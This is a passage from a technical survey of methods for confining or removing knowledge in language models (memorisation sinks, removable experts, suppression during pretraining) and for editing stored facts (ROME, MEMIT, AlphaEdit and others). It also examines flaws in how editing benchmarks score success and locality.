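Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) provide most of the evidence against forced confinement in *Memorization Sinks*. They first tried to make a model forget passages it had memorised word for word by finding the responsible neurons (the key-value pairs of the feed-forward layers) after ordinary training and deleting them. This worked much better for random strings of tokens than for ordinary stories, because the model apparently reproduces a memorised story with the same neurons it uses to write other stories.

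Ghosal and colleagues then tried a version of gradient routing in which passages that occurred many times updated only one group of neurons, the memorisation neurons, and all other text updated only the rest, the general neurons. The model became clearly worse at predicting new text even before any neurons were deleted, because the general neurons had learned nothing about language from the repeated passages. Deleting the memorisation neurons did further damage, which increased as training went on. The memorisation neurons had been active while the general neurons learned, so the general neurons had come to rely on them. Ghosal and colleagues call this co-adaptation.

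This probably counts only partly against selective gradient masking. The earlier experiment masked only feed-forward neurons and had no equivalent of the second row in the table of text types, where the model trains without the reserved weights, which directly counters co-adaptation. Shilov and colleagues also left 75% to 90% of the general text unlabelled, so most of it could change all the weights. These differences probably explain why they lost only 5% to 6% in efficiency. But that loss and the weaker English suggest that confinement still does some harm, and models of 254 million weights can't show how much it would do in a large one.

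Ghosal and colleagues propose a method without the strict division. In each feed-forward layer, 70% of the neurons are active for all text. The other 30% form a pool of memorisation sinks, and each document's identifier always switches on the same small selection of them. In ordinary training, a model partly forgets a passage before it sees it again, because other text overwrites it. The sinks assigned to a passage are off for most other text, so they keep its exact wording, and the shared neurons tend to learn less of it. The shared neurons also can't rely on any particular sink, because the active selection differs between documents. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

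In a small test, the model saw 100 stories 128 times each. Ordinary training reduced the loss on these stories almost to zero. With the sinks deleted, the loss rose to about two thirds of its value in a model that had not memorised the stories. The model then predicted new stories about as well as after ordinary training. In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, the method closed at least half of the gap between repeated and new text.

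The removal is only partial, and Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether a determined attacker could still extract the passages. The method also depends on recognising copies. It tolerated wrong identifiers on up to 10% of the repetitions, but was much less effective at 50%. A leaked address that appears on two differently worded pages would have two identifiers, so the shared neurons might learn it.

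### Moving a subject out of a finished model

All these methods have to begin before pretraining. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead try to confine a subject in a model that has already learned it. Their method, REX, works on mixture-of-experts models, which replace each feed-forward layer with many smaller ones, called experts. A router, itself a small set of weights, chooses a few experts for each token, such as 8 of the 256 in each layer of Qwen 3.5.

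REX finds the eight experts in every layer that hazardous text activates more than general text does. It adds copies of them as new experts and weakens the originals. During further training, hazardous text can change only the new experts and the router. General text trains the original experts with the new ones switched off, so the hazardous knowledge in the originals gradually fades. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and keep other text away from them. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses RMU to remove the remaining hazardous knowledge.

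The original Qwen 3.5 model answered 83.2% of WMDP's biology questions correctly. Deleting the new experts lowered this only to 62.9%, so about two thirds of the score above chance remained. The RMU step then lowered it to 32.4%, which accounted for most of the total reduction. RMU alone, with the same settings, reached 41.6%. The deletion does remove something specific, because deleting the same number of other experts from another model, Intern-S2, left that model's score almost unchanged.

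Jin and colleagues also report that the removal persists through later fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of general instructions. That result depends on who does the fine-tuning. A developer can reattach the new experts, fine-tune the full model and delete the experts again before release, but someone who downloads the released model doesn't have them. The table shows accuracy on Qwen 3.5 in both cases.

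| Model | Hazardous biology before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | MMLU after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.2% |
| RMU, separately tuned | 44.1% | 78.3% | 82.0% |
| REX, experts reattached for fine-tuning | 32.4% | 42.8% | 78.7% |
| REX, fine-tuned after deletion | 32.4% | 63.0% | 79.4% |

For a model with public weights, the last row matters most. The score returned almost exactly to its level before the RMU step. The same happened on Intern-S2 but not on the third model, Gemma 4. Fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup but left the effect of the deletion in place. REX still did better than RMU, but the fine-tuning data contained no life science, so this was a milder test than training on the removed subject. The results were better for cybersecurity, where the score rose from 28.2% to 35.9% when the fine-tuning came after the deletion.

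REX also cost Qwen 3.5 some general ability. Its MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2% before fine-tuning, mostly in biology and health. (Jin and colleagues' figure of less than three points compares the model with and without the new experts, after the earlier training had already lowered the score.)

### Suppressing a subject throughout pretraining

A filter keeps text away from the model but gives it no signal about what it should fail to predict. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, add such a signal. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary pretraining on the rest, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents:

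θ ← θ + c η ∇L(medical text)

Here c sets the strength of the suppression and was 5 in most runs.

Although gradient ascent often ruins a finished model, it did little general harm during pretraining, perhaps because the next 50 training steps repair the damage. In Glarou and Jaggi's smallest model, it balanced resistance and general ability better than six more elaborate losses.

Training programs normally adjust each step using running averages of past gradients. When both kinds of step shared these averages, the model looked much worse at medicine, but a few steps of fine-tuning removed nearly all of the difference. The model also became much worse at biology. Keeping separate averages for each kind of step avoided most of these problems.

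Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned the models on medical papers from PubMed until they predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took. Token filtering is finer than document filtering and hides the medical words inside documents. The RMU models also had the document filter.

| Weights | Document filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Filtering with suppression |
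|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.17 million | 0.16 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.18 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 0.18 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 0.23 million | 2.09 million |

In the largest model, the fine-tuning needed was about 20 times as much with suppression as with document filtering. Suppression's advantage grew with model size, but the largest model also used weaker suppression (c = 3) and a stricter token filter than the others, so size was not the only difference. Suppression reduced biology performance slightly more than document filtering did. Starting suppression later in pretraining increased resistance, but it also reduced biology performance more in the largest model that Glarou and Jaggi tested this way.

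The 2.09 million tokens are only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining text, and every method in the table eventually failed.

Filtering failed after 100,000 tokens here, while O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 300 million, because the two tests measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that require particular facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers. A model can get much better at predicting them by learning their style and vocabulary, which takes little text. On medical questions, the largest suppressed model still scored lower than the document-filtered one at the end of a longer attack, but no longer scored lower than the token-filtered one. The factor of 20 is therefore good evidence that suppression adds something to a document filter, but not of how long the knowledge itself would stay out. Glarou and Jaggi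 also did not compare their method with selective gradient masking.

### What the developer has to know in advance

| Method | What the developer needs | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Sharded training | A record of which shard holds each document | Before training |
| Data filtering | The subject, and a way to recognise text about it | Before pretraining |
| Selective gradient masking | The subject, and labels for some of the text about it and some of the rest | Before pretraining |
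| Memorisation sinks | A way to recognise copies of the same document | Before pretraining |
| Removable experts | The subject, sample texts, and a mixture-of-experts model | Before release |
| Suppression during pretraining | The subject, a filter, and removed documents to train against | Before pretraining |

Four of the six methods require the developer to name the subject to be removed in advance. A developer can do this for dangerous biology, which is foreseeable years ahead and for which sample texts exist. These methods don't help the woman with the leaked address, since nobody could have reserved weights for her before she complained. Sharded training would allow for her request, provided she or the developer can find every page that carries the address, but the developer would have to run many weaker models for every answer. Memorisation sinks could help if the same page had been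 copied many times, and they would not require anyone to know her name.

The choice of subject is also hard to change. A developer who has reserved weights for biology and later wants to remove cybersecurity has to retrain the model or use ordinary unlearning.

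## How does model editing rewrite stored facts?

Model editing changes a particular fact in a finished model, so the developer doesn't have to plan for it before training. The best-known methods, called locate-then-edit, pick the layers thought to hold the fact and compute a change to their weights. Most of them build on rank-one model editing, or ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. In one of the paper's examples, an edit makes the model place Seattle's Space Needle tower in Paris.

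### Tracing a fact through the model

To find the layers, Meng and colleagues used an experiment called causal tracing, which runs the model three times. In the first run the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", while the researchers record all its internal vectors. In the second they add random noise to the vectors for the tower's name, so the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about. The third run repeats the second but restores one clean vector from the first, at one layer and one position in the text. The effect of that vector is

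p("Seattle" with the noise and one clean vector) − p("Seattle" with the noise)

A large effect means that the vector carries information the model needs for the answer.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only the output of feed-forward layers at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The researchers concluded that the feed-forward layers in the middle of the model take in the subject's name and output stored information about it, and that attention later copies the answer to the end of the prompt.

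### Writing a new value

Model editors treat a feed-forward layer's whole list of coefficients as one key. With the key as a column k and the value matrix as W, the layer's output is v = Wk. ROME then makes the edit in three steps:

1. It puts 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name, runs them through the model and averages the keys at the name's last token. The result is k*.
2. It searches by gradient descent for an output v* that makes the model answer "Paris" when v* replaces the layer's own output. A second term in the loss keeps the model's continuation of "The Space Needle is a" close to the original, so that the tower stays a tower. No weights change in this step.
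3. It changes W so that k* produces v*, with as little effect as possible on the outputs for other keys.

The last step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C is the sum of kkᵀ over old keys, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives v*, as required. The added matrix is a column times a row, and *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) proposes using this regular pattern to identify which layer someone has edited.

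ROME uses C⁻¹ to shift an edit's side effects on other facts toward directions with few old keys. Suppose keys have only two components and C is the diagonal matrix diag(9, 1), so that the old keys lie mostly along the first axis. An edit with k* = (1, 1) then changes the output for the key (1, 0) by 10% of the edit's full amount, and the output for (0, 1) by 90%. Without C, both would change by 50%.

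Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, their dataset of 21,919 false facts. After an edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96.4% of rewordings. For questions about similar subjects, such as other buildings in Seattle, it gave the right answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Fine-tuning one layer instead lowered the score for similar subjects to 40.4%. Limiting the weight change raised it to 70.3%, but then only 48.7% of the rewordings worked. The scores compare only two answers, so a model can pass without outputting the new one.

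The edit also works in only one direction. The edited model may still complete "The iconic landmark in Seattle is" with "the Space Needle" because it stores the reverse statement separately, so changing both takes two edits.

### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

On average, ROME worked best at about the layers and the token that causal tracing had identified, and Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that the facts are stored there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the claim fact by fact. For 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, already got right, they measured the tracing effect at each layer and edited the same facts at nine layers.

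The tracing effect was a poor predictor of edit success, although edits should succeed more often where the effect is large if editing works best where a fact is stored. At layer 6, the usual choice for this model, the correlation between the two was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

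ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other editing methods and four variants of the task, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. The result is convincing for the short English prompts and models of up to six billion weights that were tested.

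They hypothesize that this happens because each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough change at one layer can override what other layers contribute. They also credit tracing with showing that the last token of the subject's name is a good place to intervene. Despite their name, "locate-then-edit" methods use an early or middle layer that works for most facts, regardless of where tracing places the fact in question.

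A location can also become outdated. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, tracked two models with seven and eight billion weights through fine-tuning. They found that the components a task depends on shift as the weights change, with attention shifting much more than feed-forward layers. They think locate-first methods look effective mainly because researchers test them on factual knowledge, which depends mostly on feed-forward layers. So a fixed choice of layer is probably less risky for facts than for skills, but this stability is not evidence that tracing identified the right layer.

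### Editing thousands of facts at once

ROME edits one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) extended it to large batches of edits with MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME constrains the new key to give exactly the new value, while MEMIT minimizes the squared error, which allows it to solve for many edits together.

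Let the columns of K₀ be the old keys and V₀ their values, and let K₁ and V₁ be the new keys and the values they should produce. MEMIT looks for the change Δ that minimises

‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖² + s · ‖(W + Δ)K₁ − V₁‖²

where ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared entries and s is the strength of the edit. The derivation assumes that training left W as the best least-squares fit to the old pairs. The first term is then a constant plus ‖ΔK₀‖², the disturbance to old outputs. Write C₀ for K₀K₀ᵀ and R for V₁ − WK₁, the change in output that the new facts still need. At the minimum the derivative is zero:

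ΔC₀ + s(ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ = 0

and solving for Δ gives

Δ = s R K₁ᵀ (C₀ + s K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

With C₀ = diag(9, 1) again, s = 10 and a single new key of (1, 0), the matrix in brackets is diag(19, 1), and the edit achieves 10/19, or 53%, of the change it needs. If the key is (0, 1) instead, the matrix is diag(9, 11) and the edit achieves 10/11, or 91%. The first edit achieves less because old knowledge is denser in that key's direction. Raising s to 100 would increase the first figure to 92%, but it would also triple the disturbance to old outputs.

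MEMIT leaves s at 1 and instead multiplies the average of kkᵀ over old keys by a constant, which has the same effect because only the ratio matters. A typical constant is 15,000. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used that value for GPT-J but 4,000 for a LLaMA model, so developers have to tune the balance between new and old facts.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first finds the vector that layer 8 should output. It then edits layer 3 to supply a sixth of the missing change, runs the model again, edits layer 4 to supply a fifth of what is still missing, and so on up to layer 8, which supplies the rest.

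The first test used 10,000 real facts from zsRE, a question-answering dataset. After the MEMIT edits, GPT-J gave the new answer to 96.7% of the questions and 89.7% of the rewordings. Its accuracy on unrelated questions was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% before. When the same edits were made one after another with ROME, accuracy was 21.0% on the edited questions and fell to 0.9% on the unrelated ones. *Joint Knowledge Editing* gives a time of about nine hours for 10,000 MEMIT edits on GPT-J, or just over three seconds each.

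### Keeping edits away from old keys

MEMIT trades old facts against new ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid the trade by allowing changes only in directions that the old keys hardly use. They split C₀ into its principal directions, discard every direction whose eigenvalue (the total squared length of the old keys along it) is above 0.01, and build a projection P onto the rest. The problem becomes

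minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖²

The term for old facts is no longer needed because PK₀ is nearly zero, so the change barely affects those facts. The second term keeps the change small, and the third protects the keys Kₚ of earlier edits.

In the two-dimensional case, AlphaEdit could not make any edit, because 9 and 1 are both far above the 0.01 threshold. If C₀ were diag(9, 0.005), AlphaEdit would block edits along the first axis and leave the second free. With a strength of 10, an edit along the second axis would then achieve 91% of the intended change. An edit with the key (1, 1) would also achieve 91%, and the output for every key on the first axis would stay the same. Keys in the small Llama model have 14,336 components, so most new keys presumably have some part in a free direction.

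Fang and colleagues prove that the projection leaves old outputs unchanged, but the proof covers only K₀, a sample of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, and only directions with an eigenvalue of exactly zero. In practice, some damage remains. After 2,000 sequential edits from CounterFact to Llama 3 with eight billion weights, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on the edits and 94.2% on rewordings, but the score on neighbouring facts fell from 89.5% to 67.9%. MEMIT scored 65.7%, 64.7% and 51.6%, which is not much better than guessing if the scores again compare two answers. After 2,000 edits to GPT-J, however, MEMIT scored 98.6% on the edits, so the size of AlphaEdit's advantage depends heavily on the model.

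*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that all three methods solve versions of the same least-squares problem. Putting infinite weight on the new facts gives ROME, and putting it on the old facts gives an update like AlphaEdit's.

### Learned editors, added memories and prompts

Other editors, such as MEND, train a second network to produce the change instead of computing it from a formula. For a single token, the ordinary gradient of a weight matrix is also a column times a row, and MEND's network learns to transform these two vectors into a better update than the raw gradient. The developer has to train the network for each model in advance, after which an edit takes little more than one gradient calculation. The results depend on the network's training data. In the ROME paper's tests on GPT-2 XL, a version of MEND trained on CounterFact passed 97.0%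 of the rewordings but kept the right answer more probable than the new one for only 5.5% of the neighbouring facts, because it had learned to apply the new answer almost everywhere. On the 10,000 zsRE facts, MEND scored 19.4%, lower than the unedited model.

SERAC, GRACE and WISE leave the model's original weights unchanged and store edits separately. SERAC keeps the edits in an external memory and sends questions about them through a separate set of weights. GRACE stores pairs of internal keys and replacement values for one layer, and applies a replacement when a question's key is close enough to a stored one. WISE puts the edits in a side network. With all three, an edit can damage an unrelated answer only if the system wrongly applies it there. The system can also fail to apply an edit to a question it should cover. In the zsRE tests reported in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing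 with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026), GRACE left every unrelated answer intact but scored 28.5% on the edited facts, no better than the unedited model.

IKE puts the new fact in the prompt and relies on the model to follow it. Jung and colleagues warn that such prompts can make the model worse at other questions. Their method, LightEdit, therefore searches a list of edits and uses a small classifier to decide whether any are relevant to the question. If none are, the original model answers as usual. Otherwise, LightEdit adds the relevant edits to the prompt and lowers the probability of the old answer's first token, because a model can still give the answer it learned in training even when the prompt contradicts it.

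| Editor | What changes | Work in advance | Work per edit | Extra work per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit | One or a few value matrices | Statistics on old keys | A short search for the new value, then a formula | None |
| MEND | Weights in chosen layers | Training a second network | One gradient and a pass through that network | None |
| SERAC, GRACE, WISE | An added memory or network | Training for SERAC | Storing the edit, usually after some training | Checking whether an edit applies |
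| IKE | The prompt | None | Writing down the fact | Processing a longer prompt |

### Why repeated edits damage a model

An editor that receives all its facts together can balance them against one another, but facts change one at a time, so a developer who wants a current model has to edit it repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J one fact at a time and found that both ROME and MEMIT increasingly disturbed neighbouring facts as the edits accumulated. ROME forgot almost three times as many of its earlier edits as MEMIT did.

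Liu and colleagues compared sequential and batch editing over 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3. With sequential editing, the edit success of both MEMIT and AlphaEdit fell sharply after about 2,000 edits, as did the model's performance on a sentiment test used to check general ability. Batch editing still worked at 10,000 edits.

They trace the difference to the total weight change Δ. For a new fact, let k be its key and r the change it needs in the layer's output. Plain sequential editing, such as MEMIT applied repeatedly, adds

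r kᵀ (C₀ + kkᵀ)⁻¹

each time. Nothing in this formula depends on earlier edits, so their side effects can pile up. The size of a single step has an upper limit, but t steps can add up to t times that limit, which is linear growth.

Newer editors, AlphaEdit among them, also protect the keys of earlier edits:

r kᵀ (C₀ + KₚKₚᵀ + kkᵀ)⁻¹

The matrix in brackets grows with every edit, so the steps shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and their sum grows like the logarithm of t.

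Batch editing does better than either, and Liu and colleagues found a sequential update that reproduces it. Let A be the matrix in brackets after the new edit. By the MEMIT formula with s = 1, the batch solution times A is the sum of r kᵀ over all edits so far. A new edit adds one r kᵀ to this sum and one kkᵀ to A, so

Δ_new A = Δ_old (A − kkᵀ) + r kᵀ

Δ_new = Δ_old + (r − Δ_old k) kᵀ A⁻¹

The only new step is subtracting Δ_old k, the change that earlier edits already cause for this key. This requires the developer to keep the original weights and calculate k and r from them, not from the edited model. The total change now has a fixed upper limit, however many edits follow.

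The difference is easy to see when keys have one component. Suppose C₀ = 9, and every edit has the key 1 and needs a change of 1. The table shows the total change.

| Edits | Plain | Earlier edits protected | Equivalent to a batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 4.7 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 7.0 | 0.999 |

The right total is 1, so after 10,000 edits the plain method has overshot a thousandfold. This example is deliberately extreme, since a sensible editor would not repeat a change it had already made. But real keys overlap, and changes meant for different facts can add up in the same direction. The limits that Liu and colleagues prove are also worst cases. They assume that keys and needed changes stay within fixed bounds, and this assumption fails when a model is close to collapse.

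The experiments broadly follow the theory. Plain methods usually broke down after a few hundred edits. MEMIT with protection for earlier edits lasted until about 6,000, when the model's weights grew abruptly and its sentiment score fell. The batch-equivalent version had neither the abrupt growth nor the collapse, which is stronger evidence for the theory than the timing alone. Four techniques that shrink each change after computing it, for example by setting its smallest entries to zero, delayed the breakdown by only a few hundred edits.

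On Qwen3, a model with eight billion weights, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT gave these percentages on CounterFact.

| Edits | Edited facts | Rewordings | Locality | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 98.8 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 72.5 |
| 5,000 | 95.7 | 51.6 | 9.9 | 72.5 |
| 10,000 | 91.3 | 49.0 | 8.8 | 70.5 |

The method's scores are clearly stable, but two of the four are low. Only about half the rewordings worked, and hardly any of the answers that should have stayed the same did, even after only the first 1,000 edits. Batch editing had identical scores at 2,000 and 10,000 edits, so matching it doesn't fix these problems. On zsRE, rewordings scored 84.5% and locality 37.2% after 10,000 edits. All these scores come from benchmark prompts, which are easier than questions in realistic use.

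The equivalence also has practical limits. Rounding errors accumulate over thousands of updates. After 10,000 edits, one way of carrying out the calculation scored 81.2% on the edited facts instead of 91.3%, while solving the batch formula directly at each step matched the batch result exactly. The proof also holds only if the edited layers don't affect one another's targets. Standard MEMIT doesn't meet this condition, because changing layer 3 alters the keys in layers 4 to 8. Liu and colleagues report that their method still performs well in that case. It was also faster, taking about nine hours to make 10,000 edits to Llama 3, compared with 16 for MEMIT and 18 for AlphaEdit.

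### Normalization and the benefit of earlier edits

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, explain stability differently. They noticed that several editors that survive long sequences, including UltraEdit and RLEdit, share a step they call lifelong normalization. These editors work from two vectors for each fact, the key and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. They join these into one vector z and rescale each of its components:

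z̃ = (z − m) / σ

Here m and σ are the mean and standard deviation over all the edits so far. If the mean of a component is 0.010 over 900 edits and 0.020 over the next 100, the running mean moves to 0.011. The editor then computes the weight change with a regularised least-squares formula similar to MEMIT's, using z̃ either directly or after passing it through a trained network like MEND's.

When Ma and colleagues removed the normalization in tests of up to 20,000 edits to Llama 3, performance collapsed immediately. They also applied the second half of a sequence of edits to a fresh model, and those edits succeeded less often than when the model had already absorbed the thousands of edits in the first half.

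Their explanation is that early edits improve the estimates of m and σ. Better estimates keep each weight change within a fixed size and make the changes nearly perpendicular to one another, so a new edit interferes little with an old one. Small changes also keep the gradients' distribution steady, which makes m and σ easier to estimate. For the same reason, Ma and colleagues built a warm-up into their own editor, StableEdit, which practises on a few similar edits before the real ones.

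The reasoning is partly circular, and the proof gets around this by assuming that the distribution's drift shrinks as editing continues. Nobody can observe this drift directly, so Ma and colleagues checked the assumption using their running estimates. These settled quickly, but a running average tends to settle anyway as edits accumulate. The experiments with and without normalization are better evidence than the theory.

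Both accounts tie stability to the size of the weight change, but Liu and colleagues bound the total change, while the other account limits each step. Perpendicular steps of limited size can still add up to a total that grows without a ceiling, in proportion to the square root of the number of steps. After 10,000 edits, the total can be up to 100 times the size of a single step, which is far less than linear growth would allow. The least-squares editors treat earlier edits as facts to protect, which leaves less freedom for new ones. The normalized editors also use earlier edits as measurements to help choose the size and direction of the next change.

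## Do edited facts hold up, and is editing better than fine-tuning or retrieval?

Many high scores for edited facts come from tests that give the model part of the right answer. When researchers removed this help, most scores fell sharply.

### How teacher forcing inflates scores

A language model chooses each token of an answer after reading the ones it has already written, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. Under teacher forcing, the evaluator replaces the model's earlier tokens with the correct ones. For a question x with the right answer y₁ … yₙ, the score is the share of positions i at which

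the model's most likely token after x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁ is yᵢ

Training works the same way, but in real use nobody can supply the right answer in advance. Suppose the right answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", with one token per word, and the model would say "Marie Curie". It gets the first token wrong. The evaluator then supplies "Wilhelm", which makes "Conrad" and "Röntgen" easy to guess, so the model scores 67% for getting two of the three tokens right, even though its own answer would be wrong.

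*The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the usual test with a more realistic one, which puts an instruction before the question, lets the model write until it stops, and uses another language model to judge whether the answer is right. The table shows reliability, in percent, for a Llama 2 chat model with seven billion weights on 10,000 ZsRE facts. Each edit starts from the original model. FT-M fine-tunes part of the model on the tokens of the new answer, and the ROME figures are for a corrected version, R-ROME.

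| Editor | Usual test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 96.4 | 74.1 |
| MEMIT | 95.0 | 68.5 |
| FT-M | 100.0 | 56.2 |
| MEND | 96.7 | 28.8 |
| WISE | 99.9 | 13.9 |
| GRACE | 98.6 | 3.3 |

Yang and colleagues also built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets. Average reliability across all editors and models fell from 95.6% to 38.9% on QAEdit. It fell almost as far on ZsRE, from 95.6% to 43.8%, so harder questions explain little of the drop.

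Teacher forcing also explains only part of it. In tests that changed one condition at a time on Llama 3, ROME's score fell from 93.0% to 85.1% when the model had to read its own tokens instead of the correct ones. The score fell much further, from 78.3% to 55.6%, when the evaluator stopped cutting the answer to the correct length. Edited models often give the right answer and then repeat it or add something false, such as "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". Teacher forcing also hides these errors, because the test ends when the correct tokens run out. A model that writes "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" three times has arguably learned the fact, so the realistic score counts both missing knowledge and failure to stop as errors.

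Sequential editing did far worse. After 1,000 QAEdit edits, average reliability in the realistic test was 9.3%. The paper describes this as the average without FT-M, but the figures in its table average 9.3% with FT-M and about 3% without it. FT-M, the simplest method, scored 40.5%.

### When a model repeats an edit without using it

An edited model can also write the new answer and still fail to use it. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, edited 1,000 ZsRE facts in a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. They then asked each question again as a choice between the model's original answer and the new one, with "uncertain" as a third option in some tests. In one example, the edited model wrote that Superman belongs to the DC Universe, but chose its old answer, "New Gods", when given both options. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance.

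| Model | Correct tokens under teacher forcing | Writes exactly the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

AlphaEdit largely passes. RLEdit and UltraEdit hardly change the model's choices, but the paper elsewhere describes both as falling below the unedited model, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Probabilities don't reliably predict the model's choices either. On direct questions, the model edited with RLEdit gave the new answer a geometric mean of about 3,500 times the probability of the old one, but still chose the new answer less than half the time.

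Gu and colleagues conclude that such editors leave the model's internal belief unchanged. A simpler explanation is that the edit works for a plain question but doesn't carry over to multiple choice. Surface compliance would then be a failure to generalize, which matters just as much to a user who wants to compare two answers.

A passage in the prompt often affected the model's answer more than an edit did. When the passage supported the new answer, even the unedited model chose that answer 88.5% of the time. When the passage supported the old answer, the AlphaEdit model chose the new one only 5.9% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model. A single outdated page could therefore override an edit in a model that searches a document collection.

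A fact may also need editing more than once. Gu and colleagues edited 1,000 answers, replaced them with false ones, and then restored the first set. With AlphaEdit, the model chose that round's target answer 79.4% of the time in the first round, 56.6% in the second and 56.8% in the third, so the success rate did not recover when they restored the first set.

Edits can also fail in models that reason before answering. Ren and colleagues edited the parameters of a version of Llama that DeepSeek had trained to reason in steps. An edit could produce the right next token, but the reasoning that followed often returned to the old fact. Some models invented explanations to reconcile the old fact with the new one.

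### Faults in locality tests

Locality tests should compare an edited model's answers with the original model's, but many benchmarks compare them with reference answers that the original model may never have given. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked an unedited Llama 3 model 2,000 of ZsRE's locality questions, and only about 33% of its answers matched the reference. The remaining questions can't show whether an edit destroyed correct knowledge, because the model already answered them incorrectly before any edit.

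The scoring adds errors of its own. The strict test requires every token of the reference to be the model's top choice, so "MIT" does not match "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Even when the unedited model's answer agreed with the reference, it passed this test only 0.5% of the time. Teacher forcing gives too much credit to wrong answers. Under it, the model scored 37.6% on questions it got wrong, almost as high as the 40.6% on questions it got right. Once the model is given "Massachusetts", the words "Institute of Technology" are likely whatever the question was.

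CounterFact's comparison of two answers is too lenient, because a model that has switched to some third answer can pass.

A locality score therefore means little without the unedited model's score for comparison. For example, the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT scored only 37.2% on zsRE, but an unedited model might have scored about the same if the test used teacher forcing, so the low score isn't necessarily a sign of severe damage.

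Liu and colleagues propose directly comparing the predictions of the original and edited models. Their baseline measure applies the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the loss from the distillation experiments, to the token right after the question. If the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the edited model gives each 0.5, the divergence is 0.02. If the edited model gives them 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.75. This comparison requires no reference answer, and small changes in the predictions produce small scores. In their experiments, the new measures reflected how strongly an editor protected old facts better than the existing measures did. A measure that covers only the first token can still miss an error later in the answer.

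### Ripple effects and belief revision

Researchers also use the term "ripple effects" for the consequences that portability measures. The change of British prime minister in 2024, for example, altered several answers together:

| Question | Before the change | Just after it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the British prime minister? | Rishi Sunak | Keir Starmer |
| Which party does the prime minister lead? | Conservative | Labour |
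| Who leads the opposition? | Keir Starmer | Rishi Sunak |
| Who was prime minister in 2023? | Rishi Sunak | Rishi Sunak |

The editing method is given only the first row. The second follows if the model knows Starmer's party. The third doesn't follow from the edit, because it depends on how he took office and who then led the losing party.

Current editors handle such consequences badly. When Ren and colleagues used AlphaEdit to apply the whole ZsRE dataset to Llama 3.1 one fact at a time, the edited model got 69.5% of the edited facts right but only 8.6% of the questions about consequences, up from 3.7% before editing. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen and colleagues, 2024) had reported similar failures, and simply putting the new fact in the prompt gave the best results there.

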